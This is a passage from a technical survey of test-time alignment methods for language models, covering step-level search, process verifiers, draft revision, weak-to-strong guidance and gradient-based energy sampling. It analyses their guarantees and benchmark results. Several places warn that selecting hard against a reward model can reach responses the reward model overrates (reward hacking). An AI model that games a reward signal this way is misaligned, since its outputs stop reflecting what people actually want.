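| ARGS | The k likeliest next tokens | The text so far with each token added | m tokens, km reward calls |
| Chunk-level beam search | K chunks for each of W partial responses | All WK extended responses | WKm tokens, WKm/L reward calls |
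| CARDS | One segment at a time | The text so far with the segment added | m tokens plus rejected segments, one reward call per segment drawn |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | One extension of each of K partial responses | All K partial responses | Km tokens, K reward calls per resampling |

### Can a reward model judge unfinished text?

All four methods need to know how a partial response is likely to turn out. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, formalise this as the *value* of the first h steps:

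$$V(y_{1:h})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\,\omega(y)\mid y_{1:h}\big]$$

Here $\omega(y)$ is the factor by which the target distribution reweights a complete response, before rescaling. For the reward-tilted distribution it is $e^{r/\beta}$. For a pass-or-fail task it is 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise, so the value is the chance that the base policy will finish correctly from this point.

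With exact values, an algorithm can reproduce the target distribution by choosing each next step with probability proportional to its base probability times its value. Rohatgi and colleagues show that this takes about $C_{\mathrm{act}}H$ draws for H steps, up to logarithmic factors, where $C_{\mathrm{act}}$ is the largest factor by which the target distribution raises the probability of any single next step. In the 20-step example, $C_{\mathrm{act}}H$ is 2 × 20 = 40. If the algorithm instead uses rejection sampling on complete responses, the number of draws depends on the largest factor for a complete response, which is $2^{20}$.

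A reward model trained on complete responses estimates how good a text is as a final answer, rather than how good the response is likely to be once finished. For the prompt "What is 17 × 24?", it may give the partial response "17 × 20 = 340, and" a low score because the text doesn't answer the question, even if the base policy would nearly always go on to write 408.

The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. On HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, Li and colleagues found that the scores of their uncertainty-based segments correlated strongly with the scores of the full responses. *TreeBoN* (2024) disputes this for responses longer than 128 tokens, reporting that even semantically complete segments had little correlation with the final score when scored a third of the way through. Both findings could hold if a score becomes informative only once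 most of the response exists. That would weaken the case for CARDS on long responses, because early selection saves the most computation.

A process verifier can also contain information that would take a very large number of samples to obtain. Botta and colleagues construct a task in which the generator writes D bits and an acceptable string must have an even number of ones. The generator picks the first D − 1 bits at random, then picks the last bit to make the number of ones odd, unless the earlier bits match a secret string. An algorithm without a verifier has to search for the secret string, and Botta and colleagues put the expected number of generator calls at $2^{D-1}$ or more. Trying the possible strings in random order would take about half that many, which is still exponential in D. A second theorem shows that generation can be NP-hard even when the generator is simple and checking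 a complete response is easy. Both tasks would be easy with a perfect process verifier, but it would have to be built first.

### How small errors compound

In practice, developers train verifiers, and these make mistakes. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct step and a fraction $f$ of the wrong ones. If steps are correct half the time, an accepted step is correct with probability $1/(1+f)$.

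| Wrong steps accepted | All 20 steps correct | All 100 steps correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 37% |
| 5% | 38% | 0.8% |
| 20% | 2.6% | practically 0 |

The 20-step search is still worthwhile if the final answer can be checked reliably. At an error rate of 5%, repeating the search until it succeeds takes about 100 step draws in total, far fewer than 21 million. A 100-step search would take more than 130 attempts at the same error rate.

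Rohatgi and colleagues prove that errors can accumulate even if every value estimate is nearly right. In their example, the base policy writes the letters a, b and c with equal probability, and any string without a c is acceptable. The estimated value is too high by a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ when the latest letter is an a, and exact otherwise. With an error of 10%, step-by-step sampling chooses a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. This is hard to notice over 100 letters, but over 10,000 it adds about 240 extra a's, nearly five standard deviations. For strings of $H$ letters, the total variation distance from the target distribution (the largest difference in the probability of any event) is at least of order $\min(\varepsilon\sqrt H,1)$. The errors in this example change how often each acceptable string appears, but never produce an unacceptable one.

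In another of their examples, the estimate reflects only the steps before the latest one. It is never wrong by more than a factor of 2, but it gives every candidate for the next step the same score, so the search does no better than a single draw from the base policy.

Frequent selection also weakens the protection against reward hacking. Choosing the best of 8 candidates at each of 20 steps can make a response up to $8^{20}$, or about $10^{18}$, times as likely as under the base model, while ordinary best-of-8 can make it at most 8 times as likely. The bound on the KL divergence rises from 1.2 to 24 nats. This lets the method reach rare correct solutions, but it can just as easily reach rare responses that the reward model overrates.

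### Going back over earlier steps

A lagging estimate cannot help choose the next step, but it can show afterwards that the last step was bad. The search can use that information only if it can delete text.

Botta and colleagues tested a rule that, when the verifier rejects the text, deletes the last B tokens, replaces them with the model's most likely tokens, and continues generating, up to Q times per response. They trained a small language model to write balanced brackets, with a single-layer verifier that reads the model's internal representations. On prompts where the model had previously gone wrong, accuracy rose from 33% to 92% with Q = 4 and B = 6. On 10,000 new prompts unlike the training data, with Q = B = 4, errors fell from 462 to 200 under ordinary sampling, but only from 240 to 179 when the sampler already excluded unlikely tokens.

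They also asked the 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama to write test cases for a Python function. Backtracking raised the share of requested test cases that were both correct and distinct from 66.0% to 71.4%. The standard error of the lower figure was 4.2 points, so the gain is uncertain. With a verifier that gave random scores, the share was 66.3%, which suggests that deleting and rewriting text helps little unless the verifier is informative.

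Rohatgi and colleagues developed VGB, a rule supported by a proof, which treats generation as a random walk on the tree of partial responses. Half the time, the walk stays where it is for technical reasons. Otherwise, it goes back one step or forward to any continuation, choosing among these moves in proportion to their weights. The weight for going back is the current partial response's estimated value, $\hat V(\text{current})$, and the weight for each continuation is its base probability times its own estimated value $\hat V$.

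When the values are exact, the forward weights add up to the value of the current response, so going back and going forward are equally likely. If the current response has an estimated value of 0.2 but its continuations average 0.02, the chance of going back is 0.2/0.22, or 91%.

The errors don't accumulate because each step forward has the same weight as the step back, once the weights of all moves from a response are multiplied by its base probability. For a step to a longer response $z$, this weight is $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)\,\hat V(z)$. In a walk with this property, the long-run share of time spent at any point is proportional to the total weight of the moves from it. A complete response $y$ has only one move, back to its parent, so its share is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\hat V(y)$. If the complete response gets its exact reward weight, this is the target distribution, whatever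 the errors in the earlier values.

The main theorem assumes exact weights for complete responses and estimates for partial responses that are always within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ of the true values. After about $H^2(1+\varepsilon)^4$ moves, ignoring logarithms, the walk is at a complete response with probability at least $1/(8(1+\varepsilon)H)$, and that response follows the target distribution as closely as desired. Counting repeated runs, the total number of moves grows roughly as $H^3$. For 20 steps, this is much more than the 40 draws needed with a perfect verifier, but the growth is not exponential.

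A second theorem gives a weaker guarantee but requires only that the ratio of estimated to true value, and its inverse, each average at most $1+\varepsilon$ at every step. For all but a fraction $\delta$ of the target distribution's responses, VGB's probability is at most $48H(1+\varepsilon)^2/\delta$ times smaller than the target's. With $H = 20$ steps, $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.1$, that factor is 38,400.

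The averages in this assumption are over the target distribution's responses. Rohatgi and colleagues show that a small average error on the base policy's own responses is not enough for any efficient algorithm to work. This is a serious problem when the base policy is weak, because developers usually train value estimates on its completions, few of which succeed.

### Comparisons with best-of-n at similar cost

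On a bracket-writing task, Rohatgi and colleagues compared VGB with choosing the best of several blocks at a time, allowing both a similar number of base-model queries. No setting of the block method beat VGB on both accuracy and diversity. In other experiments, VGB's benefits largely required extra computation.

In *Tree Reward-Aligned Search for TREASURE in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) report much larger gains. A masked diffusion model starts with every position hidden and reveals the text gradually. Their method, TREASURE, picks a hidden position, tries several likely tokens there, and keeps the partial texts that score highest. To score a partial text, it fills the remaining positions with the diffusion model's most likely tokens and gives the complete text to the reward model.

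The table gives results for 128-token texts. FK-steering is a form of sequential Monte Carlo.

| Method | Calls to the language model | Grammaticality | Positive sentiment | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 4,000 | 63.6 | 32.9 | 55.5 |
| FK-steering, 4 partial texts | 4,000 | 66.6 | 36.3 | 56.4 |
| Best-of-16 | 16,000 | 77.6 | 65.6 | 42.5 |
| FK-steering, 16 partial texts | 16,000 | 76.4 | 61.3 | 41.6 |
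| TREASURE, 4 partial texts | about 512 | 84.2 | 98.9 | 9.2 |

Sequential Monte Carlo had no consistent advantage over best-of-n here, while TREASURE did far better with fewer calls. However, the scores come from the same reward functions that guided each search, so they don't rule out reward hacking. Yu and colleagues also don't count reward-model calls. With five candidate tokens per position, as in one of their tests, TREASURE with 4 partial texts would make about 2,500 such calls, compared with 4 for best-of-4.

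In an ablation, Yu and colleagues found that TREASURE relies heavily on scoring partial text well. With 2 partial texts, it reached a grammaticality score of 77.7. When they scored each candidate using the model's predictions from the previous step, grammaticality fell to 45.0, close to the 43.2 of best-of-2.

Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, try to make each step cheaper. A small model S drafts n candidates for the next reasoning step, and a process reward model scores them. The method adjusts each score to account for the difference between the small model and a larger one, B:

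$$\tilde r=r+\beta\log\frac{\pi_B}{\pi_S}$$

It then picks a candidate by the soft best-of-n rule. If the adjusted score is below a threshold, the larger model draws n candidates for that step instead.

In tests on five reasoning benchmarks, the method was more accurate than soft best-of-n with the small model and approached the accuracy of soft best-of-n with the larger one. With Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 14 billion parameters and n = 16, it generated 51% more steps per second than the larger model alone, with a relative loss in accuracy of 3%. Because it also wrote slightly more steps per problem, the time per problem fell by only about 26%. The experiment shows that a small model can do much of the drafting. It doesn't show whether selecting between steps works better than selecting between complete responses, because the best-of-n baselines also selected step by step.

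Their theorem guarantees that a version without the fallback comes within $\epsilon$ nats of the reward-tilted distribution for the step if

$$n\;\ge\;\frac{C\,e^{2R/\beta}-1}{e^{\epsilon}-1},$$

where $R$ is the largest possible reward and $C$ is the coverage coefficient with the larger model as the comparison policy and the smaller as the base policy. The experiments used $R$ = 1 and $\beta$ = 0.05. Even if the two models were identical, so that $C$ = 1, a guarantee of 1 nat would require about $10^{17}$ candidates. The theorem doesn't explain the good results at n = 16.

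*ETS* (ICML 2026) presents Energy-Guided Test-Time Scaling, which avoids training a value model. It uses Monte Carlo sampling during generation to estimate the correction the base policy needs, and importance sampling to reduce the resulting delay. The paper proves a convergence rate and reports better results on reasoning, coding and science benchmarks, for both ordinary and diffusion language models. But estimates from sampled completions can still be unreliable when the base policy is weak. If a partial response leads to a correct answer once in a thousand completions, a sample of 8 completions will contain no correct answer more than 99% of the time, and the partial response will look worthless.

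### Steps that the base policy almost never takes

Step-level search works best when the difficulty is spread over many steps. Suppose 19 of the 20 steps are still right half the time, but the base policy gets the other one right only once in a million tries. Even with a perfect checker, finding the solution takes about a million step draws, nearly all of them at that one step. With 8 candidates per step, the search fails there more than 99.999% of the time.

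Smaller steps may help. If the difficult step consists of six tokens that each have probability 0.1, getting it right takes an average of a million draws of the whole step, but only 60 token draws if each token is checked before the next is sampled. If the difficulty lies in a single token, dividing the step doesn't help.

Botta and colleagues note that a perfect process verifier could get around this by testing every token in the vocabulary at each position, however unlikely the token is under the base policy. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that would take up to 100,000 checks per position, and the verifier would in effect be writing the response. ARGS reduces the number of checks by testing only the k most likely tokens, so it misses a needed token that a weak base policy ranks lower. Testing more tokens would also produce more text unlike anything in the verifier's training data,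 and Botta and colleagues expect the verifier to be less accurate on such text.

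## Revising drafts and borrowing a better proposer

When we select between partial responses, the base policy still proposes every step, so we will almost never find a step that it takes once in a million tries. The same model may take that step far more often given a different prompt. For instance, a model that seldom mentions the drawbacks of its advice may do so readily when the prompt asks for them.

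### Turning scores into written criticism

Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Preference Optimization*, have the model write such a request for itself. Their method works as follows:

1. Draw N responses, score them with the reward model and store them.
2. Show the model the highest- and lowest-scoring responses in the store and ask it to explain why one beats the other.
3. Ask the model to turn this explanation into instructions for improvement.
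4. Draw N new responses that follow the instructions, then score and store them.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 up to D times and return the highest-scoring response in the store.

In one of their examples, the question is how to get water in the desert. According to the explanation, the worst response is too simple, and the best one is good because it describes several methods. The instructions that follow are to add more examples and the limitations of each method.

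With D = 0, the method is ordinary best-of-N. In most benchmark tests, N is 5 and D is 2, so the model writes 15 responses, two explanations and two sets of instructions. The last ten responses come from a new prompt, so best-of-N's limit on how much likelier it can make a response no longer applies. Reward hacking remains possible because the method still returns the highest-scoring response and the reward model now also influences how responses are written.

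The ranking helps little when all the drafts are wrong. If the drafts for "What is 17 × 24?" give 398 and 418, an explanation of why 418 scored higher won't lead the model to the correct answer, 408, unless it also redoes the multiplication.

Li, Hu and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.1-70B-SFT, a 70-billion-parameter model that had learned to follow instructions but had no preference training.

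| | AlpacaEval 2, win rate | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard, win rate | MATH-500, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One response | 16.8% | 27.8% | 44.1% | 61.8% |
| After two rounds of revision | 40.5% | 33.0% | 69.7% | 71.2% |

AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard use a language model as the judge. On AlpacaEval 2, the raw win rate rises by 23.7 points, but the length-controlled rate, which corrects for the judge's preference for longer answers, rises by only 5.2, so much of the raw gain probably comes from length. The gain on MATH-500 is more convincing because it doesn't depend on a judge, but there is no best-of-15 result to compare it with.

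The direct comparison with best-of-n used 100 prompts sampled from AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and HH-RLHF, with GPT-4 as the judge. The revised responses won 65.2% of the time against best-of-30 and 57.5% against best-of-60. The comparison did not match compute. Revision used only 15 responses, but that count leaves out the compute needed for its explanations and instructions. The description of this test doesn't specify the base model or whether the 100 prompts are the total or the number from each dataset. If they are the total, the standard error is about 5 points and the result against best-of-60 could be chance.

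Li, Hu and colleagues estimate that revision takes about 9.3 petaFLOPs per query (a petaFLOP is $10^{15}$ arithmetic operations), compared with 72,840 petaFLOPs to train the same model on preferences. Because training happens only once, revision uses more compute in total after about 7,800 queries.

### Whether a weak model can use criticism

Revision beats fresh sampling only if the model is more likely to repair a bad draft than to write a good response from scratch. Suppose a fresh draw is good with probability $\sigma$ = 0.01, and each revision of a bad draft succeeds with probability $f$. One draw followed by seven revisions then produces at least one good response with probability

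$$1-(1-\sigma)(1-f)^7 .$$

This is 31% if $f$ is 0.05, compared with 7.7% for eight fresh draws. If the bad draft misleads the model and $f$ is only 0.002, it falls to 2.4%. Criticism also takes compute. If a revision uses as much as three fresh responses, $f$ has to be roughly three times $\sigma$ for revising to do as well as fresh sampling.

Results by model size suggest that a weak model may be unable to reach that threshold. Li, Hu and colleagues found clear gains with the 22-billion-parameter Mistral-Small-Instruct and with 70-billion-parameter models. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, however, the average score of the new responses fell from one round to the next. For this model the revisions mostly waste compute, but the returned response can't score below the best of the first five, because those stay in the store.

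*FinLFQA* (2025), a benchmark of long financial questions, shows a similar divide among much smaller models. Llama-3.2-3B improved when it received feedback from the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3, but Llama-3.2-1B did not. All the models tested got worse when they relied on their own feedback.

Larger models also struggle to criticise themselves. *RefineBench* (2025) scores responses against a checklist and asks models to improve them over five turns. When the models weren't told what was missing, DeepSeek-R1's score changed by −0.1% and those of proprietary reasoning models by between −0.8% and 2.6%. Telling them which checklist items they had missed helped substantially. This suggests that they struggled largely to find the faults, which a reward-model score doesn't identify.

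Revising repeatedly doesn't seem to solve this. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), models revised their answers to questions from the MalAlgoQA benchmark up to five times, and the benefit levelled off immediately. Starting from a different model's answer sometimes made the first change larger but didn't lead to lasting improvement, even though the two models made different errors on about 30% of the questions.

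*Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) cites work by Jiang and colleagues in which models kept their wrong answers even after receiving targeted critiques written with access to the correct ones. It also points out that earlier comparisons between models did not hold the draft and the feedback fixed. A small model may therefore do badly partly because it starts from a worse draft, and those comparisons don't separate this from an inability to follow feedback.

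Written criticism is most promising for a model that follows instructions well but makes poor first attempts at a prompt, such as Llama-3.1-70B-SFT. It is less promising for a small model with little grasp of the task.

### Rewriting the end of a response

A model can also revise without understanding any criticism. Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, present QAlign, which repeatedly rewrites the end of a response and uses the reward model to decide whether to keep the change. It starts from one draw and repeats three steps:

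1. Pick a position in the current response $y$ uniformly at random.
2. Keep the text before that position and let the base policy write a new ending, which gives a new response $y'$.
3. Replace $y$ with $y'$ with probability

$$\min\left(1,\;\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y')-r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)\frac{|y|}{|y'|}\right),$$

where $|y|$ is the length of $y$ in tokens. Otherwise keep $y$.

With $\beta$ = 0.5, QAlign always accepts a rewrite of equal length that raises the score from 1.4 to 1.9. It accepts the opposite change 37% of the time, or 18% if the new response is also twice as long.

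The sequence of responses is a Markov chain, since each depends only on the one before, and in the long run it follows the reward-tilted distribution. To see why, let $a$ be the text before the cut, and let $b$ and $b'$ be the old and new endings. The base probability of the old response times the chance of proposing the new ending is

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b\mid a)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b'\mid a).$$

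Swapping $b$ and $b'$ leaves this product unchanged, so without any rejections the chain would sample from the base policy. The acceptance rule tilts it towards higher reward. The length ratio corrects for any particular cut being less likely in a longer response. QAlign doesn't need the token probabilities, so it can run through an API that lets the user supply the beginning of a response.

Whether this helps a weak base policy depends on how the reward model scores wrong answers. In the earlier 20-step problem, the base policy gets each step right half the time. If all wrong answers score the same, QAlign accepts every rewrite until it finds a correct one, so its chance of success within T rewrites is at most $(T+1)\sigma$, the same limit that applies to T + 1 independent draws.

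If the score instead counts the correct steps before the first error, and QAlign never accepts a rewrite that lowers the score, QAlign keeps the correct beginning and works on the rest. It needs about 216 rewrites on average, or roughly 2,300 step draws, compared with 40 for a perfect step checker and 21 million for complete responses. A reward model that gives such precise partial credit has much of the information of a process verifier. Like step-by-step search, the rewrites stall when the solution needs a step that the base policy almost never takes.

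QAlign returns the most common answer in the chain or, for open-ended tasks, the response whose wording overlaps most with the others. Faria and Smith compared it with best-of-n and voting, using TÜLU3-8B-SFT as the base model, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, and 1,024 samples per problem.

| Method | MATH-500 | GSM8K | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 31.6 | 74.3 | 53.5 |
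| Majority vote | 49.4 | 86.3 | 62.3 |
| Vote weighted by reward | 53.0 | 85.2 | 59.2 |
| QAlign | 58.0 | 87.8 | 67.1 |

Each rewrite replaces half of a response on average, so QAlign used about half the compute of the other methods. Its 13.6-point lead over best-of-n overstates the benefit of revision, because majority voting, which ignores the reward model, accounts for 8.8 of those points. Best-of-n also peaked well before 1,024 samples, so it would have done better with fewer.

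The reward-weighted vote is a better control because it targets the same tilted distribution using independent draws. QAlign leads it by 7.9 points on average, but much of that lead comes from IFEval, an instruction-following test on which the weighted vote scored unusually low. On the other four benchmarks, the lead averages 3.3 points.

In a separate test on GSM8K, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a reward model trained for the task, best-of-n temporarily had a lower error rate than QAlign, but then best-of-n's error rate began to rise. QAlign also takes longer than best-of-n for the same amount of compute, because it has to generate its rewrites one after another, while best-of-n can generate all its candidates at once.

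Faria and Smith considered prompting the model to refine its own draft instead of rewriting the draft from a random point onward. They noted that even strong models often fail to find their own errors, and that the simple acceptance rule would no longer work for such proposals because it would need token probabilities.

### Letting a small model guide a large one

Other methods improve coverage by using a second model that is likely to write responses the base policy rarely produces. Someone has to train that model first.

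*Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) combines a large pretrained model with a small "aligned" model, meaning one trained to follow instructions. The large model generates text until the probability of its most likely next token falls below a threshold, usually 0.3 or 0.4. The small model then supplies one word, and the large model continues. The small model also determines when the response ends.

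The threshold works because pretrained models tend to be uncertain where alignment training would have changed their behaviour. When Llama-2-70B's top probability was below 0.1 on GSM8K, its first choice differed from its aligned version's more than 90% of the time. Most of the words the small model adds concern format or transitions. In one example, Llama-2-70B alone answers a word problem immediately and gets it wrong, but it works through the problem and gets it right when a small model adds phrases such as "So, let's".

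A small change at the start of a response can greatly increase $\sigma$. Suppose a good response needs an opening to which the large model gives probability 0.01, and the large model then finishes correctly 60% of the time. It takes 498 draws to have a 95% chance of at least one good response. If the small model supplies that opening half the time, it takes 9 draws.

Fei and colleagues tested three model families on 11 benchmarks, without worked examples in the prompts. The table gives average accuracy.

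| Models (large, small) | Large pretrained | Small aligned | Nudging | Large aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 (70B, 7B) | 33.8 | 42.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma-2 (27B, 2B) | 12.4 | 55.7 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
| OLMo (7B, 1B) | 28.9 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 39.2 |

The small model typically supplied about 10% of the tokens. When a 7-billion-parameter model guided Llama-2-70B, generation ran at 0.87 times the speed of Llama-2-70B alone, so a nudged response takes far less compute than even best-of-2.

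The baselines for nudging do not include best-of-n. Best-of-n with the small model would be a useful comparison, since anyone who can use nudging already has that model. With the compute needed for one response from Gemma-2-27B, the 2-billion-parameter model could write roughly ten.

Nudging works best when the large model has the necessary knowledge and needs help only with answering properly. In tests with Gemma-2, a larger base model helped a great deal, but a larger guide barely helped. Llama-3's small aligned model had also gained skills such as mathematics from its training, and pairing it with a large base model hurt performance on many benchmarks. On GSM8K, the 8-billion-parameter aligned model scored 73.3% by itself but only 68.5% when guiding the 70-billion-parameter pretrained model. Fei and colleagues also warn that a small model trained to be harmful could steer a large one the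 same way.

A gradient-based method, described later, chooses such guiding tokens without a small aligned model.

### Drafting with an aligned model

Speculative sampling is a standard way to speed up a large language model. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. The check accepts each token with a chance that depends on the probabilities the two models assign to it, and replaces the first rejected token. This rule is designed to make the output follow the large model's distribution exactly.

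Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner*, train the draft model on human preferences and change the check so that those preferences survive it. Let $\pi_S$ be the draft model before preference training and $\pi_A$ the same model afterwards. The aligned draft $\pi_A$ proposes a token $v$, and the method accepts it with probability

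$$\min\left(1,\;\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v)}{\pi_S(v)}\right).$$

After a rejection, it draws a replacement with probability proportional to

$$\max\left(0,\;\pi_A(v)\Big(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v)}{\pi_S(v)}-1\Big)\right).$$

The target distribution is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v)\,\pi_A(v)/\pi_S(v)$, which applies the small model's change from preference training to the large model. The method needs no reward model at inference time.

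Li, Wu and colleagues state as a theorem that the method reproduces the reward-tilted distribution exactly, but their proof requires the products $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\pi_A/\pi_S$ to sum to one over the vocabulary, which does not always hold.

| First word | Large model | Draft before training | Draft after training | Intended result | Actual output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | 20% | 40% | 80% | 60% | 40% |
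| "Sure" | 80% | 60% | 20% | 40% | 60% |

The draft proposes "Sorry" 80% of the time. The check accepts it half the time, and every rejection leads to "Sure", so the output is "Sorry" 40% of the time. This is only halfway to the target.

The experiments used prompts from HH-RLHF and responses of up to 128 tokens. A separate 7-billion-parameter reward model scored the responses, and its scores are shown here with the time per response.

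| Large model and draft | One response | Best-of-n | Reward-shifted sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, 0.5B draft | 5.63 (6.5 s) | 6.37 (58.0 s), n = 10 | 6.14 (10.7 s) |
| OPT-6.7B, 125M draft | 3.21 (5.5 s) | 3.28 (22.7 s), n = 5 | 3.88 (7.8 s) |
| OPT-13B, 350M draft | 3.13 (9.5 s) | 3.49 (69.4 s), n = 5 | 4.06 (13.6 s) |

The method was 2.9 to 5.4 times as fast as best-of-n and scored higher with both OPT models, though not with Llama-3-8B. For fairness, Li, Wu and colleagues limited best-of-n to reward models as small as the draft models, but this makes it a weak baseline. With OPT-6.7B, the response best-of-n chose from five scored only 0.07 higher than a single sampled response.

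The scores for ordinary speculative sampling raise a more serious doubt. It should match the large model's own score on average, but it scored 2.00 instead of 3.21 with OPT-6.7B and 3.85 instead of 3.13 with OPT-13B. These unexplained gaps are about as large as the new method's gains, and each result comes from a single run.

It is also unclear how much the drafts had learned about human preferences. Preference training lowered the average score of the 125-million-parameter draft's own responses from 3.55 to 3.18, and that of the 350-million-parameter draft's from 3.59 to 3.45. It raised the 0.5-billion-parameter draft's score from 3.49 to 3.75, but that model had scored 4.29 before any fine-tuning.

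## Moving a response along the reward gradient: Simple Energy Adaptation

Every method so far samples text from a language model and uses the reward model, if at all, only to score that text. But a reward model is a neural network, so anyone with its weights can also calculate its *gradient*, which estimates how the score would change with a small change to each part of the input. The score is a single number, but the gradient for a 100-token response with a vocabulary of 100,000 contains ten million numbers, one for each vocabulary token at each position.

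Yuan and colleagues use this gradient in Simple Energy Adaptation (SEA). SEA samples a draft from the base policy, then adjusts all of its tokens together in small steps towards a higher reward. They claim that the result is therefore not limited by the base policy or the candidate set.

### How the method works

SEA aims at the reward-tilted distribution. Let $\alpha=1/\beta$ be the weight on the reward, and define the *energy* of a response as

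$$E(x,y)=-\big(\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)+\alpha\,r(x,y)\big).$$

The reward-tilted distribution is then proportional to $e^{-E}$, so a response has low energy if it is likely under the base policy and the reward model scores it highly. Yuan and colleagues print the energy without the minus sign, but their update subtracts the gradient, so the update as printed would lower the reward.

Text has no gradient of its own, because there is nothing halfway between the tokens "408" and "418". SEA therefore works on the logits, which form a table with a row for every position in the response and a column for every token in the vocabulary. It takes these steps:

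1. Draw a response from the base policy and keep its logits, $z^{(0)}$.
2. Calculate the gradient of the energy with respect to every logit at every position.
3. Move all the logits a small distance towards lower energy and add random noise:

$$z^{(j+1)}=z^{(j)}-\eta\,\nabla E\big(z^{(j)}\big)+\epsilon^{(j)}$$

4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, usually a few dozen.
5. At each position, choose the token with the highest logit among the k tokens that the base policy considers most likely there.
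6. Ask the base policy to rewrite the result, completing unfinished sentences and removing repetition.

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\epsilon^{(j)}$ is Gaussian noise. The rewriting step is needed partly because the number of positions stays fixed, so a draft can end mid-sentence or run too long. In the main experiments, SEA runs four of these chains from different starting points.

The multiplication example shows what the gradient does at one position. Suppose that the only possible tokens are 418, 408 and 398, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, and that they earn the rewards from the first example in this report. If the reward of a blend of tokens is their average reward $\bar r$, the gradient of the reward with respect to the logit of token $v$ is

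$$p_v\,(r_v-\bar r),$$

where $p_v$ is the token's current probability. The table uses $\alpha$ = 10 and $\eta$ = 0.1, and leaves out the noise and the base-policy term.

| | 418 | 408 (correct) | 398 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1.4 | 1.9 | −1.2 |
| Probability at the start | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| Change in logit, first step | +0.07 | +0.15 | −0.22 |
| Probability after 1 step | 67% | 26% | 7% |
| Probability after 7 steps | 44% | 53% | 3% |

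After seven steps, the correct token ranks above the wrong one without the model having to sample it. This works only because the reward model scores 408 higher than 418. If the scores were reversed, the same procedure would strengthen the wrong answer.

Real reward models are trained on tokens rather than blends, so SEA uses a *straight-through estimator*. To calculate the energy, it gives the models only the top token at each position, here 418. Small changes in the logits usually don't change which token is on top, so the true gradient of that choice is zero almost everywhere. SEA therefore calculates the gradient as if the models had received the softmax blend of 67%, 24% and 9%. This gradient is only an approximation and can favour a swap that would lower the reward.

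Unlike best-of-n, SEA also needs the weights of both the base policy and the reward model. The reward model has to accept the base policy's vocabulary, since each column of logits must correspond to the same token in both models.

### COLD and MuCoLa

The update in step 3 is a form of *Langevin dynamics*, a sampling procedure that takes gradient steps with added noise. On a smooth energy function, with small steps and the right amount of noise, the points it visits eventually follow a distribution proportional to $e^{-E}$. Without the noise, it would move to the nearest low point.

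*COLD Decoding* (Qin, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) introduced Langevin dynamics to energy-based text generation. The goal was to make the output of a left-to-right model satisfy constraints on the whole text, such as filling in the middle of a story so that it leads to a given ending. An ordinary sampler generates the middle without using the ending, while COLD's gradient passes information from the ending back to every earlier position.

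SEA's code builds on COLD, which also works on logits. COLD takes 2,000 steps and reduces the standard deviation of its noise from 1 to 0.01, so that it explores early and settles later. Human raters scored the overall coherence of its stories at 2.96 out of 5, compared with 2.87 for an earlier gradient method and 2.70 for ordinary left-to-right generation, which ignored the ending.

The main difficulty is turning the final logits back into fluent text. If "Sorry, no" and "I can't" are equally good replies, logits that favour both equally can decode to a mixture such as "I no". COLD therefore chooses each token only from the k tokens to which the language model assigns the highest probability given the preceding text. A small k keeps the text fluent by keeping it close to what the language model would have written. Qin and colleagues found that raters' grammar scores fell from 4.38 at k =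 2 to 3.80 at k = 100. COLD still draws several samples, 16 in the story task, and selects one.

*Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models* (Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov, 2022) moved the search from logits to *embeddings*, the vectors that represent tokens inside the model. Its method, MuCoLa, starts from random tokens, takes up to 250 Langevin steps, and after each step replaces every vector with the embedding of the nearest real token. Without this replacement, most low-energy results were garbled text. A network trained on real text gives unreliable scores to inputs that correspond to no text, and gradient steps readily lead to inputs that it scores too well.

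Embeddings are also much smaller than rows of logits. Kumar and colleagues found it hard to fit the logits for more than about 20 to 30 tokens on common graphics cards, and they add that sampling over logits takes much longer to converge.

### Whether these samplers reach their target

*Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation* (Du, Amini and colleagues, 2023) shows that neither COLD nor MuCoLa samples from its target distribution, no matter how long it runs.

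COLD's problem is that a distribution over continuous points can differ greatly from one over tokens, even when both use the same energy formula. Suppose two tokens sit at −1 and +1 on a line and have equal energy, so each should appear half the time. If the energy function has a deep valley at 0.3, a point that corresponds to no text, Langevin dynamics will spend nearly all its time there, and rounding to the nearest token will almost always give +1.

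MuCoLa has a different problem because it calculates gradients only at real tokens. If two energy functions have the same gradients at those tokens but different values, MuCoLa behaves identically on both. Their target distributions differ, so it can't be right for both. In a toy language model with two words, Du and colleagues found that COLD ended far from the target, while MuCoLa came fairly close at some step sizes but never matched it.

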